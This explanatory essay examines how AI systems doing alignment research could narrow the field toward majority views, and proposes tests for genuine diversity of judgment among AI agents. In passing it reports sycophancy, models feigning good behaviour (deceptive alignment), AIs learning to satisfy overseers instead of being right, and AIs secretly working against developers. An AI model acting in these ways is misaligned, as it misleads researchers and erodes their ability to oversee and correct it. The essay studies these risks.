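# Preserving heterodox positions in AI-assisted alignment research

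## Why AI-assisted alignment research can lose minority views

Alignment research tries to make AI systems, including ones more capable than their overseers, reliably pursue what people intend. The field is young, and its members disagree about what the problem is and how to solve it. Many run experiments on existing models. They test for cheating and flattery, try to read a network's internal computations (interpretability), or build oversight schemes in which AI helps people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Others do theory because they doubt that such experiments will settle much until someone understands agency and intelligence better. A few would rather slow AI development or enhance human researchers than trust AI systems to help with alignment research.

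Each of these camps has its own research agenda, a sustained programme with its own view of the problem, methods and idea of success. These agendas can differ very widely. In the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports that some people think theoretical work is basically the only kind that matters, while others think it is basically irrelevant.

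Money, staff and computing power are spread unevenly across alignment research. A heterodox position is a reasoned view of the alignment problem or its solution that most of the field doesn't support or that most of its resources don't go toward. Many heterodox positions are wrong, but they are still useful because they give someone a reason to run experiments or challenge arguments when the majority sees no point in doing so.

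AI systems now do a good part of this research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) tracks, among other things, how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of that work in August 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that the share was under 1% in February, and explains that "led" means the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. The figure covers all AI research and development, so the share for alignment alone could be higher or lower. It also rests on Claude's own ratings. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude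 evaluator assigned the level of automation.

Minority views are probably at less risk when AI carries out research tasks than when it chooses them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how its employees start with work that someone else has specified and, at the most senior levels, decide which problems are worth working on. Claude has begun to follow the same progression. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgment about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic has also set automated alignment researchers (AI agents that propose ideas, run experiments and report results with little human direction) to work on one alignment problem, and compared them with two people working for a week.

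### How one view could take over

If the systems making these choices share one outlook, the result could be consensus capture, where the prevailing view determines what researchers propose, test and approve, so hardly anyone produces evidence against it. This could happen through a chain of ordinary steps without anyone suppressing other views, though the evidence for those steps is uneven.

A language model first learns from its training corpus, and a view that fills much of that corpus shapes the model more than a view found in only a handful of texts. Carlsmith points out that alignment as a whole offers few examples of good work and few experts who could give feedback, and a minority agenda within it will offer fewer still. *On the ethical and moral dimensions of using artificial intelligence* (2025), which deals with AI in medical literature reviews, calls the expected result "epistemic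 conformity", meaning that AI systems reinforce the ideas and frameworks of dominant knowledge systems. The paper argues for this effect but does not measure it, and it leaves open what a model does when someone asks about an obscure position. A model may describe such a position quite well on request but never raise it unprompted, and most of what happens in automated research is unprompted.

After this first stage, developers train the model further on judgments of its answers, which makes answers that evaluators approve of more likely. The known hazard is sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Carlsmith describes a team that asks its AI for a plan and gets one that plays to the flaws in the team's own thinking. Sycophancy favours the prevailing view only if most of the people asking and rating hold that view, since a dissident who asks a leading question will get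 agreement too. It is therefore plausible, but still conjecture, that this training favours prevailing opinions about alignment. Developers want research at the level of top human experts, but human experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so Carlsmith also asks whose idea of a top expert the training would follow.

The same kind of model then proposes ideas and grades them. There is fairly good evidence on proposing, which the next part of this section covers, and some evidence on grading. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) cites work by Shin and colleagues, which found that reviews written by language models focus on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do. A grader with that bias would approve a competent extension of an accepted method and undervalue an unusual proposal. If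 the proposer and grader learned from the same texts, their errors may also be correlated, meaning that they tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The grader's opinion would then add confidence without adding much information.

Finally, the output joins the literature, where other researchers read and cite it, and enters the training data for the next model. Evidence from the wider sciences, discussed below, gives some support to the first part of this step. The idea that the next model comes out narrower because of what its predecessor wrote is conjecture, and so is the loop as a whole. Developers choose their training data and could exclude this output.

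A field captured by one view can still look diverse. A thousand AI agents can write reports with different titles, tones and topics, but these differences may all be surface variation, which leaves predictions, verdicts and choices of what to test unchanged. Minority views survive through diversity of judgment, meaning differences in those predictions, verdicts and choices that persist when someone varies the wording and the instructions.

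### What models propose when they start from the same papers

Chen and colleagues took 11,683 papers from three large machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, and used a language model to restate each paper's core idea as a motivation and a method. They then traced each idea back to four to eight earlier studies from which it could have developed. They gave nine models only the titles and abstracts of those earlier studies and asked each model to find a gap and propose a new idea. Each paper therefore had one human idea and nine machine ideas, all with the same background.

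The comparison depends on labels from a model, GPT-5.4-mini, which sorted motivations into seven categories by the kind of gap they addressed (such as a contradiction, a missing explanation or a risk of failure) and methods into seven categories by the kind of contribution they made. Two authors checked the labels on 150 papers and agreed well with the model. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.84 for motivations and 0.81 for methods.

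Most of the gap comes from one category, the "bridge" motivation, which is the idea that some literatures, methods or bodies of evidence are separate and should be connected. This motivation appeared in 12.1% of the human ideas and in 47.1% to 64.2% of the ideas from each model. Methods built on synthesis or unification made up 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'.

To measure the overall spread, Chen and colleagues used normalized entropy. If p is the share of ideas under each heading, it is

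H = −(1/log₂ 7) × Σ p log₂ p

which equals 1 when all seven headings are equally common and 0 when a single heading takes everything. Human motivations scored 0.926 and the models' between 0.550 and 0.758. Raising seven to the power H gives an effective number, here the number of equally common headings that would produce the same spread. It comes to about 6.1 for the human motivations and to between 2.9 and 4.4 for the models. On methods the difference was smaller, 0.920 against a range of 0.723 to 0.879.

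Rewording the prompt did not remove the preference for bridging. Two models moved further from the human distribution when they worked from summaries of the full earlier papers instead of the abstracts. In the small model Qwen3-8B, longer reasoning in thinking mode raised the share of bridge motivations from 49.7% to 71.1% and lowered entropy from 0.658 to 0.481. Models from two different families also produced ideas that were closer to each other than to the human idea. For the same paper, the ideas of Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a textual similarity of 0.83 to each other, and of 0.72 and 0.78 to the human idea, on a scale where 1 means identical direction.

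Someone reading the proposals one at a time could easily miss all this. The annotating model scored Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as less formulaic and slightly more specific than the human ones, but their distribution was still shifted toward bridges. A research manager who approves each proposal on its merits can therefore end up with a narrow programme even if every approved idea is good.

Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to one sentence and compared the main operation in human ideas with that in ideas from two of the models. "Integrate" was the main operation in 34.2% of model ideas and 2.35% of human ones. "Replace" accounted for 0.92% of model ideas and 9.13% of human ones, and "decouple" for 0.21% and 2.33%. Someone who thinks that an agenda rests on a mistake will usually want to replace part of it or separate two things that it conflates, whereas integrating ideas keeps them all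 in place. The difference suggests that models will produce few heterodox proposals, but this is an inference, since the classification covers kinds of gap and method and has no category for ideas that oppose the prevailing view.

How far the comparison can be trusted depends on what published papers represent. They show which ideas a research community collectively turns into finished work. They are a much poorer guide to the ideas people first have, because researchers drop ideas that fail, reviewers reject others, and researchers word the remaining ideas in their final form after the experiments are done. The human ideas also had an advantage in fitting the material, because the earlier studies were found by working backwards from each finished paper.

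The study compares human ideas from thousands of teams with sets of machine ideas that each come from one model, so it can't show whether a model is narrower than an individual researcher. That is still the relevant comparison for consensus capture, because the worry is that one model will stand in for many teams. However, journals and conferences had already filtered the human ideas. Even if a future model closed the gap by matching the published distribution exactly, it would reproduce that filter, and views that were rarely published would remain rare.

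The models dated from 2025 and early 2026, and each had one attempt, without tools or collaborators. Chen and colleagues caution that interactive agents or other prompts might narrow the gap. Their data also don't show what any model thinks of a particular alignment agenda. Finding that out would require asking models for verdicts on named agendas, with reasons and predictions, and checking whether the answers stay the same when the wording changes.

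### Whether science narrows when scientists use AI

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI tools can leave scientists believing they understand more than they do. In an interview with *Scientific American*, they distinguished two kinds of monoculture. In a monoculture of knowing, research drifts toward the questions that AI tools are good at answering. In a monoculture of knowers, AI replaces human thinkers, and its single standpoint replaces theirs. The comparison of research ideas is relevant to the monoculture of knowers, and there is evidence on a much larger scale for the monoculture of knowing.

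Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. A language model trained to detect AI methods classified 310,957 of them as using AI. To compare breadth, the researchers mapped the papers so that similar work lay close together, then measured the diameter that each sampled batch covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The contraction appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 sub-fields. AI use was also associated with scientists engaging 22% less with one another's work.

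The contraction is modest, at under 5%, but the individual incentives that accompany it are large. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and came to lead research projects 1.37 years earlier. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, which announced the study's publication in *Nature*, gives nearly the same figures. If each scientist does better by adopting the tools, nobody has much personal reason to resist the collective narrowing, and the narrower work is also cited more. The claim that AI-assisted output comes to dominate a literature rests on this limited support.

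This evidence bears only indirectly on alignment research. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics. Most of the AI in their data consists of older tools for analysing data, such as support vector machines and convolutional networks, and they treat their results on generative AI as preliminary. The figures on breadth are also associations, which may arise because scientists drawn to well-mapped topics are the ones who find AI useful. The mechanism might still carry over. Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data did a good deal to explain which topics were AI-heavy, while funding and the topics' original impact explained almost nothing. In alignment, the counterpart to data-rich topics would be questions that already have a benchmark and a quick experiment, so an agenda with neither would lose out whatever its merits.

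### Why a lost view is harder to recover in conceptual research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some domains, people can judge the work by a single number, such as how well a model predicts internet text. Much alignment research is less tidy but still resembles ordinary science, in that people run an experiment, argue about what it means, derive a prediction from each interpretation and run another experiment. Carlsmith calls this empirical alignment research and is fairly optimistic about automating it, because humanity has a good record of evaluating such work. Conceptual alignment research is the part that people can't yet check by experiment or formal proof. It includes critiques of methods that nobody can test yet, theories of agency, accounts of how AI might cause a disaster, and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). People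 have to evaluate this work by thinking and arguing, without a result at the end that shows who was right. Carlsmith judges the human record here to be pretty weak, with disagreements that persist for a very long time.

His concern is evaluation in general, but it has a consequence for minority views. If an AI-run programme drops an empirical hypothesis too early, evidence about it still turns up when an experiment meant for something else gives an unexpected result, or a new model behaves as the hypothesis predicted. A conceptual view can't be recovered this way. It depends on people who understand it well enough to answer new objections, and once they have gone, the field has no means of noticing that it dropped something. A model can summarise the texts they leave behind, but a summary of what someone argued in 2018 doesn't show how they would reply to an objection from 2026.

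Theoretical questions can later become testable, which makes losing minority views more harmful. Carlsmith notes that hypotheses about deceptive alignment (a model that feigns good behaviour) and about AI-assisted oversight were once matters of theory, and that people became able to test them as AI improved. Until then, only argument could support these ideas. A research system that pursued only views with current experimental support would have excluded them during those years.

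Carlsmith partly answers this concern. He thinks people can probably build an AI researcher on the level of top human experts without major conceptual advances that can't be tested. Automated empirical work could then test methods for evaluating conceptual work, such as debate between AIs, interpretability, and studies of how a model's behaviour generalises. If that is right, minority conceptual views need protection only until better judges are available. He concedes that these tests are harder to run in the domains closest to philosophy, where the truth is difficult to establish and people agree less about what counts as good work. A panel that validates a new AI judge in such a domain will tend to validate it against the panel's own opinions, and minority views would then be evaluated by a judge that is officially validated but shares the majority's bias.

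### What happens if people hand the work over

All of this assumes that people are still choosing and checking. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt considers a later stage, in which AIs do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, manage other risks, and make the strategic decisions. He assumes a rushed handoff and sets aside the danger that the AIs are secretly working against their developers.

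He warns that AIs could still become deluded, or form echo chambers that stop them from changing their minds. He imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of instances working in parallel for months, each at perhaps fifty times human speed, so that each does the equivalent of a decade or two of human work. He thinks this scale and duration may make good judgment harder to maintain. People would have few chances to interrupt, since they would be slow and might lack the context to notice a problem. A view that most instances dismissed in the first week might then have no defender for the equivalent of a decade or two.

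Greenblatt nevertheless rejects the common objection to handing the work over to AIs that alignment researchers disagree so much that good judgment must be very hard to get right. He names four people who disagree a huge amount: Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thinks AIs with judgment comparable to that of any one of them would probably be good enough. He argues that evidence can resolve many of the disagreements and that, with so much labour available, the AIs could pursue many strategies at once. Poor judgment within this range would slow the work, perhaps by a factor of five. Human researchers would have the same disagreements if they did the work instead.

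If Greenblatt is right, losing a minority view mostly slows the research down, but there are two reasons not to treat that as settled. First, the slowdown could be serious. Greenblatt guesses that well-prepared AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over outside dangers. With so little time, a fivefold slowdown is serious unless the AIs can gain more, as he expects they could. Second, each of the four researchers formed their judgment in a field that included the other three, along with critics who published objections and couldn't be switched off. An echo chamber seems most likely when a hundred thousand copies of one researcher's judgment work with nobody who holds the other views. The claim that any of the four would do is therefore most believable for a system that keeps getting input from the other three.

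When it is unclear which habits of reasoning to give the AIs, Greenblatt suggests combining several to capture a range of human perspectives "with some weighting we pick". He also suggests testing each way of reasoning on comparable questions, though he grants that these may be hard to construct. Such tests could set the weights for empirical disputes, but somebody has to set them by judgment for conceptual ones. If the majority sets them, or a model trained on the majority's writing does, a minority view can be formally included but given too little weight to affect what anyone tests.

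## How to tell different judgments from different wording

Anyone who sets up several AI researchers to preserve minority views has to check that they disagree, because their reports can differ in wording, and even in ideas, while their judgments are the same.

Two agents might report on whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, can catch the model lying. They differ only in wording if their reports share almost no sentences, with one warning of "distribution shift" and the other of "brittleness", but both recommend the same probe with the same caveats. They differ in ideas if one recommends the probe and the other wants a second model to cross-examine the first. Even then, they may share the same judgment, expecting these methods to work on today's models but fail on stronger ones, and wanting to run the same benchmark next. They differ in judgment if one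 expects the probe to fail on the next model and would stop the work, while the other expects it to keep working and would build on it.

The number of different ideas that agents propose is an unreliable measure of how much their judgments differ. Nine agents can pursue nine methods while sharing one belief about what the problem is, and two agents with the same method can disagree about whether it will ever work. Counting ideas is still worthwhile because it is easy and catches the most obvious failure, in which every agent proposes the same thing.

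### Counting ideas

The effective number of ideas works like the effective number of headings in Chen and colleagues' comparison of human and machine ideas. It is the exponential of Shannon entropy, here without the scaling that made 1 the maximum. With p as the share of proposals in each family of ideas, the entropy in bits is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The effective number is 2 to the power H. (With natural logarithms it is e to the power H, which gives the same result.)

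Suppose nine agents each choose a way to detect lying. Six train probes, one sets up cross-examinations, one looks for contradictions between answers, and one edits the training data. The probe family, with a share of 6/9, contributes 0.39 bits of entropy, and the other three, with shares of 1/9, contribute 0.35 bits each. The total is about 1.45 bits. The effective number of families is 2 to the power 1.45, or about 2.7, which means these four families are as diverse as 2.7 equally common ones. If all nine agents had chosen separate families, the entropy would be 3.17 bits and the effective number would be nine.

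The effective number depends heavily on how finely the proposals are sorted. Splitting the six probe agents into three kinds of probe, with two agents each, raises it from 2.7 to 5.7 without any new proposals. It is therefore best to fix the families before reading any proposals. Chance also matters with so few agents. If one of the six had picked a method of its own, the figure would have been 3.7. Reporting the largest family's share also helps, because a value near three can come from three equal families or, as here, from one family with two thirds of the agents.

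### Counting judges

There is a similar number for judges. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose that each judge's error has variance v and that the errors of two judges have an average correlation of r. The average of n judges then has an error variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent judges would have an error variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

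m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, m approaches but never exceeds 1/r. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average r of 0.77 for three language models on forecasting questions. At that value, three judges are equivalent to 3/2.54, or 1.18, independent judges, and adding more judges of the same kind can never raise that number above 1.3. At r = 0.2, which is within the usual range for human forecasters, three judges are equivalent to 2.1 independent judges and the ceiling is five.

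The formula requires that the judges have roughly equal error variances, that their opinions count equally, and that someone knows the right answers. The ceiling also requires that new judges correlate with the panel about as much as its current members correlate with each other. Suppose a fourth judge joins three that correlate with each other at r = 0.77. If it also correlates with each of them at 0.77, the effective number of judges rises from 1.18 to 1.21. If it correlates with each of them at only 0.2, the average correlation falls to 0.485 and the effective number rises to 1.63. But a judge that answers at random will also have a low correlation with the others, so the effective number means little unless someone checks accuracy too.

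The formula also misses any error that is the same on every question, because correlation only measures how errors vary together. If three judges score every theoretical proposal two points too low, and the test set contains only theoretical proposals, their errors may be uncorrelated. The formula then counts them as three full judges, although their average is still two points too low. A test set that also included empirical proposals would reveal the bias as a correlation. A test for bias against a minority agenda should therefore include both that agenda and its rivals.

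In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The formula assumes that all pairs of models are equally correlated. The actual correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a second method without that assumption gave 2.16. The effective number for human annotators was 5.79.

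Agreement among the nine models was weaker evidence than it looked. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, whereas nine equally accurate, independent judges would have been right on more than 99% of the items they agreed on. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. The figures imply that they gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these and split between two wrong answers on the other 22. Kohli's calculation scores answers only as right or wrong, so it treats both cases alike, even though the models disagreed in the second.

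Kohli treats the answer most of 100 human annotators chose as right, so a judge who takes a defensible minority reading of an ambiguous sentence counts as wrong. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared a panel of 32 models with the full spread of human answers on this task and two similar ones. By Kohli's measure, the panel was worth about two votes. It was worth 2.3 to 3.8 people when they measured how closely it reproduced the human spread, and 4.2 to 6.5 when they measured how varied its errors were. An effective number is therefore hard to interpret unless its author says what it counts. A more varied panel can also be worse. In a four-judge panel that Li and colleagues constructed, the variety of errors rose by 14% while the squared error of the panel's answers rose by 25%.

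The correlation also depends on the questions. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports an average of 0.49 among 13 judges on two datasets labelled by people, and 0.71 on a third labelled by GPT-4. A few extreme items can also distort the correlation. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of two models correlated at 0.83 on average. Methods that limit the influence of extreme items gave about 0.65, which raises the ceiling only from 1.2 judges to 1.5.

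### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

A well-known claim that models all think alike shows how easily measures of text can mislead. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (October 2025) studied models' answers to open-ended requests from real users. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and measured the similarity of pairs. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers. In the paper's main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the researchers reported that the answers formed "just two primary clusters", time as a river and time as a weaver.

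Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reexamined this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 mostly newer models, and the original team gave them another 2,150 from 43 models, though not the 25 behind the main example. A language model then recorded what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the older ones. Weaving appeared in 13.6% and 3.3%, and was not among the two most common images in either set. Both sets had one dominant image and a long tail of rare ones. The original two clusters appeared in a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, and a plot of this kind captured only about a third of the variation in the new answers and less than a fifth in the older ones.

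The effective number of images in the new answers was 6.23, but this overstates their diversity because 132 answers listed several metaphors. Among the 617 that used a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river, and the effective number was 1.86. AI researchers can likewise seem more diverse than they are by listing six possible approaches and then pursuing the usual one, so it is better to count the approach each agent actually pursues.

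The second problem was the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarities with those between answers to different requests, which Schaeffer and colleagues put at about 0.11. That baseline makes 0.8 look more remarkable than it is, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary whatever ideas they contain. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs passed the 0.8 threshold, depending on whether a language model or a clustering method had sorted the ideas.

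Part of the original claim still holds. Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2% of same-request pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is still two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The newer models were also about as repetitive as the older ones, with an average similarity of 0.805 among one model's answers. Nobody disputes that one image, time as a river, dominates. Neither paper establishes whether people would give more varied answers, and people have used that image since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small collection of human answers, but they suspected that language models had written most of them and didn't use it as a baseline.

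The reanalysis doesn't address another of the original findings, which bears more directly on judgment. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings per answer and found that the models' ratings tracked the human average less closely where people disagreed. Some of this drop may be statistical, because an average of conflicting ratings is noisier. If the rest is real, models are weaker judges on contested questions, which are common in alignment research.

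Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether telling the models to be "a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés" would produce more variety. By one measure, the embeddings spread in nearly three times as many directions (120.2, up from 43.7). But the effective number of ideas only rose from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to 34% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The number of answers it could not classify roughly doubled, and these may have been new ideas or just odd wording. Writing metaphors is different from judging research, but someone who uses a similar instruction to give an AI researcher a standpoint should expect the wording to change much more than the ideas.

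### Six tests to run before crediting a remedy

The tests below run roughly from least to most effort. They apply to any arrangement meant to produce diversity, such as a second model, an assigned standpoint or an appointed critic.

| Test | Pass condition | Does it need a known answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Code the ideas by content | The effective number of ideas is clearly higher than for the same number of ordinary runs of one model | No |
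| Compare errors | Adding the agent raises the effective number of judges, and the panel's accuracy doesn't fall | Yes |
| Remove the role instruction | The agent keeps its differing verdicts when it has only its notes and results | No |
| Expose the agent to peers | New evidence or arguments can change its verdict, but a head count can't | No |
| Ask for predictions that differ | Agents' probabilities for a named result differ by more than repeated runs of each agent do | Only to score them |
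| Check whether any decision changes | Leaving the agent out changes what people test, stop or approve in at least some cases | No |

Whoever sorts the proposals by idea should not know which agent wrote each one. A language model can do most of the sorting if people check a sample, but a model from the same family as the agents may put an unusual proposal in the nearest familiar category. The comparison with ordinary runs matters most. If nine runs of one model without special instructions produce the equivalent of 2.7 distinct ideas, and nine agents with assigned standpoints produce the equivalent of 3, the standpoints have added almost nothing.

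Comparing agents' errors requires questions whose answers they can't have read, such as the results of unpublished experiments or of replications that finished after the models' training. The questions should also resemble the decisions that the agents will face, because a low correlation between two agents' errors on general-knowledge questions is weak evidence about whether they will misjudge the same alignment proposal.

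An agent told to be a sceptic will give sceptical verdicts, so we learn little from them. A better test is to let the agent work under that instruction for a while, then give its notes and results to a fresh copy without the instruction and ask for the verdicts again. If the copy agrees with everyone else, the difference came from the instruction. If it still dissents, the work has produced something that supports the dissent. However, notes written in a partisan tone can carry the instruction's influence over, so it is worth repeating the test with only the results.

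Agents that differ only in their prompts will probably fail this test. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked labels for online shopping data. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. Changing the prompt added little compared with changing the model family. An agent that fails the test may still be useful, because it can find good arguments for a position without holding it, but its verdict should not count as a separate vote.

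**Exposing the agent to peers.** One copy of the agent sees only how many others disagree with it, a second sees a false count in the other direction, and a third sees the others' arguments without a count. An agent that follows the count in both directions has no stable judgment, and its minority view will disappear once the agents start to share their work. An agent that no argument can move also fails, because it is only playing a part. Experiments in which models debate one another provide ready-made versions of this set-up.

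**Asking for predictions.** "The probe is promising" and "the probe is risky" may describe the same expectation. Asking each agent for the probability that the probe will still catch 90% of lies in the next model can show whether they do. If one agent says 80% and another says 30%, and each agent's answers vary by no more than five points across repeated runs, the agents disagree. If the answers vary by thirty points, the gap may be noise. After the experiment, researchers can score the predictions by squared error, where lower is better. If the probe reaches 90%, the first agent scores 0.04 and the second 0.49. One result is weak evidence of which agent predicts better, so the comparison needs a series of predictions.

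Some conceptual agendas make no claims about existing systems. Failing them for that would be wrong, because it would exclude the work that is hardest to recover once lost. Their defenders can still make conditional predictions, such as what they expect to happen if a model can plan over months, or say which argument would change their minds.

**Checking decisions.** This test compares the same batch of decisions made with and without the agent's contribution. If the same next ten experiments are chosen both times, the agent's dissent has had no effect. A minority view should lose most of the time, so a single batch may not be enough to show its influence. An agent can also fail because the decision rule gives it too little weight. Nonsense can change decisions too, so passing this test means something only if the agent has passed the others.

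### Testing ways of reasoning on past questions

People who organise alignment research often have to choose between ways of reasoning, such as extrapolating from experiments and arguing from what a capable agent would have reason to do. In the Redwood Research post on deferring to AIs, Greenblatt proposes testing such ways of reasoning on questions that have since been settled. This is difficult with human schools of thought because their members seldom left a record of predictions. With AI, researchers could simulate that record by giving a model a particular way of reasoning and only the information available before each question was settled, then recording what it predicts.

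The model may have read how things turned out, so Greenblatt suggests controlling the training data. If filtering out the relevant texts proves too hard, developers could train a new model from scratch by distillation, in which it learns from another model's outputs, or use only data from before a very early cutoff. For example, two copies of a model whose data stop in 2018 could estimate how likely later models are to feign good behaviour during training, with one copy reasoning from the experiments of the day and the other from theoretical arguments about agents. Researchers now have evidence on that question, so they can score both copies.

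He also suggests using other fields, such as string theory, where people have more experience judging the work. Unpublished research is another source. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk both have some that may resemble the alignment work that is hardest to check, and researchers could see whether an AI reproduces or improves on the findings.

This is probably the best available way to compare errors on questions that resemble live disputes, but it is still only a proposal and has weaknesses. Whoever picks the past questions knows which side won, and could favour it without meaning to. Alignment is a young field with few settled disputes, so luck could decide the comparison. A model trained only on old data may also do badly because it is weak, though this matters less if the same model tries every way of reasoning. Greenblatt himself warns about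 overfitting. If developers keep adjusting an AI until it does well on one set of tests, they need a second, quite different set to check whether it has improved at anything else.

Even with better data control, tests on settled questions will tend to favor a way of reasoning that suits experimental questions, because settled questions are the ones that experiments could settle. That result is fair for an agenda that makes experimental claims, but it is weak evidence against an agenda whose main claims nobody can test yet.

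### Where nobody knows the answer

Comparing errors and replaying past questions both require known answers. Expert consensus can't supply them, because a dissenter who is right would count as wrong. For the same reason, a panel can't validate an AI judge against the panel's own opinions. Correlating the agents' verdicts without known answers doesn't help much either, because two agents that agree may both be right or may share a mistake.

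Greenblatt sees a related problem in domains such as philosophy, where no amount of effort gives people a highly accurate answer. If developers test or train against human judgment there, they may produce an AI that approximates human judgment, including its errors. He thinks they could get some warning by deliberately training an AI with worse oversight and then evaluating it with better oversight. A large drop in performance would suggest that the AI had learned to satisfy its overseers. But this only works where better oversight exists, and it may not exist for the most contested conceptual questions.

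The other tests still work without an answer. An organiser can find out whether agents have different ideas, whether a dissent survives social pressure and the removal of the instruction that prompted it, and whether it changes what gets tested. Passing these tests justifies saying that a remedy has preserved a different judgment, but not that the judgment is good or that the remedy has improved the research. Agents can still give probabilities, even if nobody can score them for years. Recording them with their dates takes little effort, and some of the predictions will become testable as models improve, as happened with the hypotheses about deceptive alignment.

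## Using several models and different source texts

An organiser who wants AI researchers to disagree can begin by varying the models and their source texts. Running models from several companies costs little more than running one. Giving copies of one model different papers requires an expert to spend some time choosing the papers. Training new models on different corpora can take tens of thousands of hours on specialised chips.

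### Models from several companies

Language models often make the same mistakes, even though the companies that build them have different staff and keep their data and methods private. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace's with 349 models and Stanford's Helm with 71. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On Helm, the models matched 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

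Models can agree more often than chance because some wrong options attract anyone who doesn't know the answer, so the differences between pairs of models are more informative. Sharing a developer was associated with only 2 percentage points more agreement on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. On Helm, accuracy was more strongly associated with agreement. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree about 74% of the time even if different companies made them. Different company names also don't guarantee different models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

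Shared mistakes also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, less accurate models got marks that were too high, because wrong answers that matched the key counted as right. More accurate models got marks that were too low, because their right answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong. A correct minority position in alignment research would likewise be marked wrong if the grading model rejected it, and adding a second grading model that shared the mistake wouldn't correct the result.

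The error correlation of 0.77 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* comes from 568 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered with a probability. Leaving out questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training barely changed the result (0.78). The paper contrasts the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that comparison is shaky because the human range comes from earlier work, not from the same questions. Also, each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all forecasters share the same outcome, which by itself raises the correlation. Two forecasters who said roughly 50% to everything, each with small random variations, would have almost perfectly correlated errors. Human forecasters measured this way might also score well above 0.3.

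Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, gave 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages to 23 models with downloadable weights. The average similarity of two answers was 0.857 when they came from one model, 0.750 when they came from different models and 0.657 when they came from different people. Using different models therefore closed about half of the gap between one model and different people. These figures measure how similar the texts are, which has the problems exposed by the Artificial Hivemind dispute, and they are weak evidence about whether verdicts differ. Some of the smallest models looked diverse only because their output in languages such as Basque was incoherent.

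### Results on newer models

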